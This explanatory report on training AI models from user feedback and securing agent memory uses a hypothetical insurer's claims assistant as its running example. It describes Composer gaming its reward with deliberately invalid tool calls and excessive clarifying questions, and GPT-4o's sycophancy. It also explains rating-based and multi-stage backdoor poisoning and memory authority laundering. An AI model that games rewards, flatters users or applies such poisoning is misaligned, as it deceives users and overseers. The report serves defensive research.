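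Edits contain more detail than ratings but often leave out the reason. When the handler deleted the request for a plumber's report, the record showed only the deletion. The handler might have known about the £500 threshold, or the customer might already have posted the report. A system that learned from the edit alone could infer either reason. Asking handlers for a one-line reason would take a few seconds and turn the edit into a written correction.

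Written corrections can supply knowledge that a model lacks, which also makes them hard for another model to assess. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared revised answers that models wrote with and without access to users' feedback. The revisions that used feedback fixed the problem significantly more often. But when a fix depended on the feedback, AI judges often preferred the worse answer to the corrected one. If the insurer used an AI judge to screen handlers' corrections, the judge might reject the £500 correction because a letter that asks for more evidence looks more thorough.

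Task outcomes are usually the closest to what the insurer wants. It could check whether a claim was reopened, whether an ombudsman upheld a complaint or whether a payment matched the policy. But an ombudsman's decision may arrive long after the adapter used to write the letter has been retired, and the decision depends on the handler's work as well as the assistant's.

### When users thank the assistant for failing

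Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, measured what happens when a system mistakes politeness for success. A small model with 0.6 billion weights attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online store. Each night, it trained an adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted. Kongsilp varied the judge and scored the model from 0 to 100 on 50 tasks not used in training. An untrained model scored about 13.

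When attempts were judged by their true outcomes, the average score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the average was 55 on day 7 but only 27 on day 14. Runs in which the model also read the user's reaction did no better, averaging 23 on day 14. In a year-long version, the average fell to 5, below its starting point.

Kongsilp also trained a separate model to score users' reactions, and kept it frozen so that the shopping model's training could not affect it. An early version did badly with simulated users who behaved more like real people. One user wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The shopping model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The scoring model gave this reaction its top score. In three of the five runs, the shopping model almost stopped buying anything after one night of training on one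 to three exchanges like this.

The next version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. If the user was only being polite, sarcastic or silent, the system learned nothing. On 2,622 recorded reactions, the new reader misclassified 1.0 per cent of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8 per cent for the previous version. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59 per cent instead of 70 per cent. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 achieved with true outcomes. The fifth fell to zero after the model learned from a single give-up.

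The four successful runs then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although almost everything they had learned from was correct. A strict filter can therefore also fail, though more slowly. Kongsilp attributes the decline to too few lessons.

A user's reactions cannot reveal information that the user never had. Kongsilp repeated the experiment on a customer-service benchmark where simulated customers could see the conversation but not the company's database. The system read their reactions correctly, yet 80 per cent of the lessons it accepted came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Training on true outcomes also lowered the overall score on this benchmark, so misleading thanks were not the only problem.

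The sizes of these effects may not carry over to larger models or real customers. Kongsilp designed the simulated shoppers, and in the store the model mostly learned to complete a purchase. Still, the insurer's customers are in much the same position as those in the benchmark. A customer can judge whether a letter is clear, but not whether the assistant has registered the claim correctly. The insurer should take the signal about registration from its claims system, even when the customer sounds grateful.

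### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on how programmers respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

1. Software in the programming tool records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and distils them into rewards.
3. A training algorithm adjusts all the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.
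4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and starts collecting responses to it.

The five-hour cycle helps training because Composer learns mostly from responses to its current version. Feedback on an old version could keep reinforcing a behaviour after it had stopped being useful.

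Cursor checked the results with an A/B test, which compares outcomes for users given different versions. For Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. Whether code survives is a better signal than whether somebody clicked "accept", because programmers tend to remove code that causes trouble, though code with an undiscovered security flaw survives too. Cursor did not publish the starting rates or the number of users, so it is hard to tell how much difference a programmer would notice.

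Composer also found ways to earn better rewards without doing better work, a problem called reward hacking. In one case, Cursor had been cleaning its data by discarding any example that contained an invalid call to the tools Composer uses to read files and run commands. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it.

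An example with invented numbers shows why training would favour this. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1 and a broken call earns 0. If Composer has a 30 per cent chance of success, a real attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so a broken call scores higher. The same is true whenever the chance of success is below half. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as bad examples.

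In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Programmers do want questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

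Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is riskier with live training but also easier to detect, because real users notice when a model isn't helping them. That is plausible for programmers, who can run the code, but less so for insurance customers, who may never learn that they were entitled to more. The insurer's assistant could learn a similar trick, such as passing every difficult claim to a handler, because handlers can't correct a letter it never drafts. The insurer would need to track how often the assistant passes claims on, as well as how often handlers correct it.

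Cursor expects coding agents to work for hours before returning to the user. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because the user would judge finished work instead of a single edit. A claims assistant that handled whole claims would face the same trade-off.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an often useful signal contributed to this behaviour.

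OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

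OpenAI has not published the weights it gave to these signals, but an invented example shows how the weights can change which answer wins. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.2 points higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the primary reward counts for 90 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.13. If its share falls to 60 per cent and both signals stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.08.

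OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the model's sycophancy, and no deployment test checked for it specifically. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the few users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Those A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the sycophancy, so a model that had learned to please raters would tend to pass.

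Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to their impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results looked good.

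Meta found a similar problem in version 12 of its character model when a reward model trained on user traffic gave that version's answers the higher score more than 70 per cent of the time, but engagement fell in a live test. The character model had also started using far more emojis. Nie and colleagues describe this as overfitting: the character model had learned to score well on the reward model instead of satisfying the people whose preferences the reward model was supposed to represent. Meta changed its annotator instructions and data mix, and reduced emoji use over the next three versions.

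Meta found the problem because its live test measured something other than the reward model's score. The insurer could likewise train on handlers' corrections and measure reopened claims in its live test. That measure would also have to be worth improving, since a measure such as engagement can rise while users become worse off.

### Ratings as a method of attack

Users have manipulated chatbots since at least 2016, when Microsoft released Tay on Twitter. People coordinated to feed it abusive material, Tay began posting racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. When Meta released BlenderBot 3 in 2022 and invited the public to rate its replies, its researchers planned for trolls. They found that the best methods for detecting trolls were based on a user's behaviour over many messages rather than on each message alone.

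Tay's attackers posted in public, but researchers have since shown that prompts and ratings can be enough to poison a language model. They consider an attacker who is an ordinary user and cannot edit the model's answers or see the rest of the training data. The attacker prompts the model to give either a false answer or a normal one, more or less at random, then upvotes the answer if it is false or downvotes it if it is normal.

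The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about 7 billion weights. Their main test used 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest were ordinary feedback. They applied preference tuning to the model using the whole set, then removed the attacker's instructions and asked it to choose between a true and a false statement about an animal that does not exist. The model chose the false statement 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 51 per cent afterwards, or 65 per cent if the attacker's prompts had also contained the question. Its score on a short general-knowledge test stayed at about 60 per cent, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

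Adding more honest feedback gave little protection. In a test with fake financial news, the model chose the false headline 34 per cent of the time before any poisoning. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, it still did so 73 per cent of the time. According to the researchers, every poisoned rating pushes the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do not counteract it. The number of ratings an attacker needs therefore depends little on how many honest users there are.

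The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer instead of choosing between two. False facts about the animal and the news hardly appeared at ordinary levels of poisoning. Even when half of a 10,000-item training set was poisoned, only 16 per cent of answers contained false claims. The attack was more effective at producing insecure code. With 200 of 2,000 training examples poisoned, 60 per cent of the model's open-ended solutions had a particular security flaw. The researchers suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact.

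The results also depended on the training method. The main experiments treated each rating as a separate good or bad example. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the reported rates were only 11 per cent for multiple choice and 5 per cent for open answers. The researchers also assembled the training data themselves instead of attacking a live product, and commercial developers may have filters that would remove some of it.

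The result with insecure code is the most worrying for the insurer. Its assistant can already write letters with or without a request for evidence, so a fraudster who wanted fewer checks on small claims would not have to teach it anything new.

### Limiting each person's influence

The simplest defence is an eligibility list, which names the only signals that may lead to training. The insurer's allow-list already does this. It includes no ratings, and nothing a customer does can directly change the adapter, so a customer could not carry out the attack above. A dishonest handler could still try something similar with corrections.

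This wastes information, because customers know when a letter is confusing. The insurer could let staff read low-rated letters and write corrections where they agree with the rating. The rating would then point to a possible problem without becoming a training example.

A cap limits how many examples any one account may contribute. If an attack needs *P* poisoned examples and the cap is *c*, the attacker needs at least *P*/*c* accounts, rounded up. If 250 ratings are enough and the cap is 5, the attacker needs 250 / 5 = 50 accounts. If 100 ratings are enough, as they were in the fake-news test, the attacker needs 20 accounts.

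The protection depends on how hard it is to get those accounts. On a website where anyone can register with an email address, one person could open 50 in an afternoon. At the insurer, each handler's login belongs to an employee whose identity the company has checked, so an attacker would have to recruit 50 employees or hack their accounts. Everything done on a handler's behalf also has to count toward the cap. Otherwise the handler's email agent could submit hundreds of extra corrections under its own name.

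A cap on how many training examples one source can contribute should be a fixed number instead of a percentage. Meta limits each character to 3 per cent of the conversations it selects for training, which stops popular characters from dominating. The same cap would be weak protection against poisoning. It would allow an attacker 300 examples in a dataset of 10,000, and more as the dataset grows, while the number needed to poison the model stays about the same.

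Caps also limit honest experts. The insurer may have only one handler who understands subsidence claims, and a cap of five corrections a month would discard most of what that person knows. Capping each person's corrections per topic would help, because the expert could still correct many different mistakes but couldn't submit the same correction fifty times.

Trust weighting makes some people's examples count for more than others'. The training algorithm multiplies each example's influence by a number that reflects the contributor's record. If new accounts have a weight of 0.1, then 50 of them with five ratings each have the influence of 50 × 5 × 0.1 = 25 ordinary ratings. An attacker who wanted the influence of 250 ordinary ratings would need 500 such accounts, or would have to behave well until the accounts' weights rose.

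The difficulty is deciding whom to trust. Many systems could measure trust by how often a person agrees with everyone else, which would catch most trolls. But it would also penalise the first handler to notice that the £500 threshold had changed, because everyone else would still be following the old rule. A better measure for the insurer is how often a supervisor has upheld the handler's corrections after checking the policy. Trust takes longer to build up this way, and an attacker with a trusted handler's password has more influence than one with a new account.

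### Training that tolerates bad feedback

Some false feedback will get past any limit on contributors, so researchers have also tried to make the training itself more robust. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who swaps the labels on pairs of answers, so that the worse answer appears to be the preferred one. Their defence does not try to find the swapped labels. It calculates how much damage each swap could do and reduces the influence of the most dangerous pairs. The score for pair *i* is

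*s*ᵢ = β ‖ψ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − ψ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ′)‖

where *x*ᵢ is the prompt, *y*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ′ are the two answers, ψ turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and β is a training setting. The score is high when the answers are very different. It stays the same whichever answer carries the "preferred" label, so the defender can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. One version of the method removes the *K* pairs with the highest scores, where *K* is the largest number of swaps the defender expects. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

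Yang and colleagues tested both versions on 160,000 pairs with 30 per cent of the labels swapped, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured the resulting model's distance from one trained on clean data, where zero means no difference. When the attack targeted the highest-scoring pairs, the distance was 0.155 for standard training, 0.064 for the softer method and 0.018 for removal. The benefit was much smaller against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen behaviour. With an extra penalty for moving away from the starting model, the distance was 0.130 without removal and 0.118 with it.

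The defender must guess *K*. If the guess is too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method throws away good data. With fewer swapped labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack. The guarantee also applies only to log-linear models, a simple class, and the tests on more complex models are preliminary. Another problem for the insurer is that the pairs with very different answers may be the most valuable. A correction that changes a letter from refusing a claim to paying it matters more than one that fixes the greeting.

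*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li et al., 2026) describes a way to reduce a system's dependence on any one piece of feedback. A user comments on one attempt at each task and moves on. The system then makes seven more attempts on a saved copy of the task. A frozen copy of the original model reads the first attempt and the user's feedback, writes a marking guide, and uses it to score the new attempts. Training uses only these scores.

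The method can tolerate some errors because it compares the attempts with each other. Suppose the score for an attempt is *r* + *b* + *e*, where *r* is its true quality, *b* is an error shared by all the attempts and *e* is an error specific to that one. If misleading feedback makes the guide score every attempt too high by the same amount, *b* rises but the ranking doesn't change. Only *e* can change the ranking. If *e* is always between −ε and ε, the top-scoring attempt can be at most 2ε worse than the best one, which happens when the best attempt scores ε too low and the top-scoring one scores ε too high.

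On a series of AI research tasks, this method improved a small model's performance during use by 10.7 points over the same model without training. Training only on the attempt the user saw improved it by 5.6 points. Tan and colleagues also ran short tests with imperfect feedback, in which half the feedback was missing, users gave a score without comments, or the feedback was misleading 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the time. Even when feedback was misleading 80 per cent of the time, the model did better than it had before training, and better than a version whose marking guide did not use feedback.

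This is consistent with the success of the rating attack. Tan and colleagues measured the model's overall task performance with simulated users and did not test whether someone could plant one chosen falsehood. Such an attack would leave most of the model's abilities intact, as the poisoned Zephyr model's steady general-knowledge score shows.

### Attacks that combine several sources of data

The insurer controls only the last part of its assistant's training. Its supplier has already trained the base model on examples of good answers and on people's preferences, and attackers could have tampered with either dataset. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens when someone poisons the data for more than one training stage. They tried to plant a backdoor, in this case a hidden tendency to comply with harmful requests only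 when a prompt contains a particular phrase.

Poisoning up to 4 per cent of the refusal examples in the first stage seemed harmless after clean preference tuning with DPO, which cut the attack's success rate to zero. Poisoning 1.5 per cent of the preference data alone produced a success rate of 92.8 per cent. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the refusal examples and 1 per cent of the preference data raised it to 100 per cent. Clean preference tuning had evidently suppressed the backdoor without removing it, and a small amount of poisoned preference data restored it.

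The two attacks strengthened each other more when the second stage used a reward model and reinforcement learning. Poisoning only the first stage, or only 5 per cent of the preference data, achieved almost nothing. Doing both largely succeeded on the bigger models but not on the smallest. Testing each stage separately can therefore give false reassurance, which Sanderson and colleagues call the "single-attacker illusion".

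These combined attacks used the same trigger phrase in both stages, which suggests one attacker or close coordination. When the researchers gave two independent attackers different phrases, each had a separate effect, and the later one dominated if both phrases appeared together. Two unrelated attackers would therefore be unlikely to help each other by accident. But an attacker who had poisoned the supplier's data could complete the attack with a few corrections at the insurer, and neither company would find much wrong with its own data. The insurer therefore has to screen the corrections it adds and also test the assembled assistant, including the supplier's model.

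Monthly training adds another risk, because each adapter builds on what came before. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn a series of tasks without keeping examples from earlier ones. The attacker could corrupt the data for only one task and knew nothing about the model or the other tasks. Ordinary image corruptions still damaged what the model had already learned and made it worse at learning later tasks.

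Pawlak and colleagues propose detecting a poisoned task from its task vector, the change in the model's weights that training on the task produces. The insurer could similarly compare each month's change in the adapter with those of previous months, and investigate an unusual one before training on top of it. But image corruption is a cruder attack than a few well-written corrections, and a careful fraudster's corrections might not make the month's change look unusual.

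## Tracing an update to the person or document behind it

The insurer's allow-list works only if the software can identify whose material the assistant is learning from. Suppose a claimant with a burst pipe writes in an email that the insurer waives the plumber's report on claims up to £5,000. A handler asks the assistant to summarise the correspondence, and the assistant saves a note: "No plumber's report needed under £5,000." Because the handler was logged in, the software records the note as the handler's, and the claimant's sentence can become a proposed team instruction.

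Authority laundering means storing material in a form that gives it more authority than its source had. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for deliberate exploitation and calls the underlying failure "authority collapse". It can happen even when the stored claim is true and contains no hidden instruction. Even if the claimant were right about the £5,000 limit, their email would not be enough to change how the household team handles claims.

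### How often memory systems lose the source

Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise its later use, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion. The researchers gave the histories to seven language models, each with seven different sets of instructions for writing memories. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored at least some unauthorised claims as if they had the user's authority.

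On average, the models kept 26.0 per cent of the unauthorised claims. They gave too much authority to about two-thirds of those, or 17.8 per cent of all the unauthorised claims. Agents given memories that had lost their source took the unauthorised action 50.3 per cent of the time.

In a version where the models had to keep the claim, 55.8 per cent of the unauthorised claims gained authority. That fell to 9.9 per cent when the models were also told to preserve who had spoken, how certain the speaker was and whether the user had agreed. In a separate test of a complete system, automatic source labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9 per cent to zero, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40 per cent.

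A more capable agent will not necessarily notice that a stored memory is wrong. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, found that every model they tested as a memory writer created false authority in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. When two different models acted on the same stored memories, their rates of unauthorised action differed by less than one percentage point in each domain, so the researchers recommend directing audits and defences at the stored memory.

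The wording of a note often doesn't reveal its origin, because a good summary of a claimant's email can look exactly like a good summary of a supervisor's message. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, therefore assigns origin from the channel through which material arrives, such as an authenticated user's message or an approved tool, and never from the text. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) shows that a long-running agent can also hide where a request came from within a single session, when it shortens its conversation history to save space. Its remedy is to give the component that authorises actions the user's complete messages in order, instead of a summary.

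### What a memory record has to contain

Provenance is the record of where a memory or training example came from and how it was transformed. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework called Verifiable Memory Governance, in which every memory entry carries four pieces of information besides its content. The right-hand column applies them to the note about the plumber's report.

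| Field | What it records | The insurer's note |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The authenticated person or system responsible for the content | The claimant, through the claims inbox |
| Scope | Who may currently retrieve the entry | The handler on this claim |
| Provenance | The original events and every later summary or merger | The email, then the handler's request for a summary |
| Version | Which revision of the entry this is | Version 1 |

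The framework has five requirements, and two of them concern the origin of a memory. Write authorisation holds if, for every entry *m* in the memory,

source(*m*) exists and auth(source(*m*), *m*, *t*) = 1

where *t* is the time of writing and auth equals 1 only if the software has authenticated the source, tied it to this particular entry and found that the policy allows the write. An "approved" label inside the note doesn't count. If the insurer records the claimant as the source, the note fails the test for a team instruction. If it records the handler, the same note passes, so the requirement is only as good as the way the insurer assigns sources.

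The second requirement, provenance visibility, is met if an authorised auditor can retrieve the entry's complete history, including every original event and every earlier version that contributed to it. If the assistant later merges the claimant's note into a summary of burst-pipe cases, the summary's record has to lead back to the email.

The other three requirements limit who can retrieve an entry, let the owner restore an earlier state, and cap how much of a deleted memory people can still recover. Lin and colleagues suggest testing write authorisation by counting how many planted memories get through at a fixed false-alarm rate. They suggest testing provenance by measuring what fraction of entries an auditor can trace to an original event. Neither these tests nor the allow-list checks whether a memory is true.

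### The least-trusted-source rule

Many notes have more than one source. A conservative rule gives a derived entry no more authority than its least trusted source:

authority(*m*) = min { authority(*s*) : *s* is a source of *m* }

Suppose the insurer gives unknown sources a rank of 0, claimants and other outsiders 1, handlers 2 and supervisors 3. The household supervisor writes that burst-pipe claims under £500 need no plumber's report. The assistant combines this message with the claimant's email in one note, which has an authority of min(3, 1) = 1. The assistant can use the note as background when it discusses the claim, but not to support a change to the team instructions.

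Taking an average would give the note a rank of 2, the same as a handler's, so the claimant would gain authority just by appearing next to a supervisor. With the minimum, repeating a claim doesn't raise its rank either, so twenty emails with the same claim still have a rank of 1.

Under this rule, the supervisor's genuine instruction also loses its authority. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, reduce this loss by applying the rule to each claim in a note and counting only the sources that support that claim. The £500 limit keeps a rank of 3 because it rests on the supervisor's message alone, while the £5,000 limit gets 1 because it rests on the email. A statement that the supervisor's waiver covers this claimant's pipe needs both sources, so it also gets 1.

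Somebody with enough authority can still raise a claim's rank by confirming it. In Xu and colleagues' design, the platform must record the confirmation as a separate event and tie it to the same person, target, type of risk and scope. For example, a supervisor who reads the email and agrees to waive one report has not approved a £5,000 limit for everyone.

### Recording how a note was derived

The rule needs a reliable record of each note's sources. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system of the same name that builds one in three steps. The writer of each entry signs it with a private cryptographic key, which proves who wrote it and exposes any later alteration. The system then adds a fingerprint of the entry to a log that nobody can rewrite without being detected, like the log of applied updates that the insurer also needs. Finally, it links the new entry to the older entries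 that the agent could see when writing it.

Each link has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the older entry influenced the new one. MemLineage numbers trust from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number is worse, and calculates

trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }

where *c* is the new entry, *p* is an older one and τ is a threshold. This is the least-trusted-source rule on a reversed scale, with weak links left out. Before a sensitive action such as sending money, a gate checks whether the memories behind it descend from an external source.

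Ouyang and Hou tested three scripted attacks, which always succeeded without a defence. Signatures alone stopped the attack that used an unregistered writer but not the two in which the agent signed the harmful entry, because a genuine signature on a laundered note proves only that the agent wrote it. Adding lineage reduced all three success rates to zero. In 20 trials with a live model, the attack succeeded 25 per cent of the time without a defence and never with MemLineage, although with so few trials the true rate with it could be as high as 16 per cent.

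MemLineage also preserved all four harmless workflows in the scripted test. A harder test used 13 sensitive actions whose context mixed trusted and untrusted material. A simple rule that treated the whole context as untrusted allowed none of them. When MemLineage separately checked the source of each detail, such as the payee and the amount, it let nine actions complete and still blocked the attacker's values in all 13.

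MemLineage's weak point is its reliance on estimated weights. If a note's influence on the next summary starts at 0.9 and each further link is 0.7 times as strong as the one before, the fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. With τ set to 0.3, MemLineage ignores that link. Because it trusts entries with no strong links, a claimant's sentence would become trusted after five rounds of summarising. It also trusts entries with no recorded source. A strict setting blocks sensitive actions based on such entries, but it also blocked one of the four harmless workflows, in which a user had directly stored an instruction to send an email.

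### Allowing some uses of a claim and refusing others

An insurer can't throw away everything that claimants write, because much of its work is reading it. Xu and colleagues' "non-amplification firewall" lets untrusted memories inform an agent but limits the actions they can justify. It assigns each proposed action a risk level. Material from a web page or email is enough to justify reading a document. Opening a page requires support from the user's own history, and any purchase, message or password change requires a recorded confirmation from the user. The assistant could therefore quote the bank details in a claimant's email, but could not pay money into that account based only on a memory of the email.

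In one test, a model turned 30 malicious and 12 legitimate scenarios into stored memories. The firewall reduced the attack success rate from 93.3 per cent to zero, and the agent still completed all 12 legitimate tasks. A filter that looked for suspicious text reduced the rate to 20 per cent on the same scenarios but blocked half the legitimate tasks. It had no effect on a second set of attacks with subtler wording.

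These results depend on accurate labels. In a larger set of scenarios, the researchers removed 20 per cent of the provenance records. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 81.4 per cent of the legitimate tasks. When they forged 10 per cent of the user confirmations instead, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded. The legitimate tasks came with confirmations already in place, so the tests don't show how often a real handler would have to confirm something, or how soon they would start clicking "yes" without reading.

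The firewall controls what an agent does, but a claims assistant can also cause harm through what it tells people. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, control answers as well as actions. Their system gives every claim a kind, which can be a description, an attribute, a preference, a rule or a permission, in increasing order of force. It also gives the claim an authority, the strongest kind that its source may establish, and a scope, the people whom that authority covers. The claim's effective level is

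level(*c*) = min(kind(*c*), authority(*c*))

The claim "No plumber's report is needed under £5,000" states a rule. Its level is only "description", because it came from an outside email, which doesn't have the authority to set rules. The system retrieves the claim if a handler asks what the claimant wrote about the report. If the handler asks whether to request a report, the answer requires a rule, so the system leaves the claim out before the model sees any memories.

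When several people share an agent's memory, it matters whose requests each memory can influence. In a test with a medical-records agent, one user planted misleading reasoning that made the agent look up the wrong patient for somebody else. Without a defence, the agent ran the wrong query in 69.0 per cent of these attacks. With SAFE-Mem, the agent still drafted a query for the wrong patient 72.4 per cent of the time, but SAFE-Mem blocked all of those queries from running. It removed 2.0 per cent of the memories that harmless questions would have used, compared with 71.4 per cent when each user had a separate memory.

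SAFE-Mem leaves the planted claims in storage, which keeps the evidence for a later investigation. In the main test with GPT-5.6-terra, 38.0 per cent of the attacks wrote their claim into memory, but the claim reached the model in only 1.1 per cent of cases. Because the claims stay in storage, the protection disappears if someone copies the memories into another product without their labels.

### Who may see a memory

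Provenance also affects confidentiality. The supervisor might tell handlers which details suggest a fraudulent claim, and that advice should not turn up in a letter to a claimant. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, attaches to each memory the set of people who were present when the system recorded it. A note derived from several sources normally gets the intersection of their audiences:

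audience(*m*) = audience(*s*₁) ∩ audience(*s*₂) ∩ …

If the supervisor's advice went to the whole household team and the email exchange involved only the claimant and one handler, a note that combines the advice and the emails is available to that handler alone. The software supplies a memory to the model only when everyone in the current conversation belongs to that memory's audience. If the software can't identify someone, it supplies only public memories.

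Liu tested the rule on 10,000 synthetic histories with several participants. Ordinary retrieval, which ignores audiences, put at least one forbidden item into 82 per cent of the contexts it assembled. Audience-bound retrieval put none into 200,000 contexts. These figures measure exposure, not successful attacks, because Liu's system controls who may see a memory but not what it may authorise.

The restriction made useful memories easier to find. The share of relevant, permitted evidence among the top five results rose from 0.674 to 0.972 because facts about other people no longer took up places in the list. A simpler design that kept a separate memory for each session scored 0.740. The guarantee fails if the software misidentifies a participant, and the insurer would have that problem with any login that several handlers share.

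### Coarse rules and fine labels

Li and colleagues ran SAFE-Mem and several alternatives on the same benchmark. Attack success in the table is the share of attack cases in which the agent's answer endorsed or acted on a planted memory. Recall is the share of 249 explicit requests to remember something for which the agent later answered correctly. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Attack success, GPT-5.6-terra | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Recall, GPT-5.6-terra | Recall, GPT-4o-mini |
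|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 49.8 | 75.9 | 79.5 |
| MemLineage | 24.6 | 45.4 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| Louck's rule, applied to whole entries | 2.7 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6 | 6.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |

MemLineage does poorly here because it guards sensitive actions, while the benchmark scores answers. Louck's rule stops nearly all the attacks but also loses most of what users asked the agent to remember, because those requests usually came with a web page, email or document. A looser reading of the rule, which protected only security-related values, let 39.4 per cent of attacks through on GPT-4o-mini.

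SAFE-Mem avoids most of this loss by separating the user's sentences from the document's, but its developers ran the comparison, and the AI judge that scored the answers agreed with human labels only 83.5 per cent of the time. The system also relies on a language model to assign some of its labels. The model's labels for whether a user had asked the system to remember something matched human labels on 84.0 per cent of sentences. When the researchers paired genuine requests with hostile documents, the system failed to give 6 to 10 per cent of the requests their proper authority, which made it less useful, but it never made the security error of raising a document's authority.

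Coarse records also cause each deletion to erase more memories. Lin and colleagues describe a test of LinEra, a system that deletes a source together with every memory derived from it. Forgetting 1 per cent of the conversation erased 73.0 per cent of the derived memories when the agent had summarised whole sessions, but 3.8 per cent when it had summarised four turns at a time.

For the insurer, the right choice depends on how far an error would spread. Fine-grained labels suit the notes a handler uses on a single claim, where losing most of the correspondence would make the assistant useless. Team instructions affect every letter the team sends, so the insurer can apply the least-trusted-source rule to whole notes. If the rule blocks a genuine instruction, the supervisor can retype it in a minute.

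### The missing check before storage

Most of these defences act when an agent retrieves or uses a memory. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that carry information from one task to the next. They found more research on accumulating and retrieving that information than on governing it, recovering from errors or giving it up. They call validation "the missing gate" and say it should come straight after an agent writes a memory, before the agent organises that memory with others. Their survey is not exhaustive, but Lin and colleagues noticed a similar gap in Mem0, a widely used memory system. Its published description explains how a model chooses to add, update or delete an entry but does not specify a separate authorisation step.

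A bad memory becomes harder to isolate once an agent has learned from it. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, agents distilled new skills from old ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and also removing all the skills derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do, including 26 benchmarks and datasets. None of those benchmarks evaluated the whole chain from original evidence to final action, and few systems reported records that would reveal tampering. An insurer choosing a memory product would therefore have to run its own test of the chain, for example by sending a harmless marked email through the claims inbox and checking whether an auditor can trace every resulting note back to it.

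### When the update is in the weights

Tracing an update gets harder when a system stores what it learns as numbers. Lin and colleagues give the example of MemT-1.0, a model that keeps its memory in a table of numbers and changes it with each update. An auditor can compare a written summary with its sources, but correcting a fact in such a table requires evidence linking particular updates to what the model later recalls. Ordinary training creates the same difficulty on a larger scale, because thousands of examples adjust the same weights.

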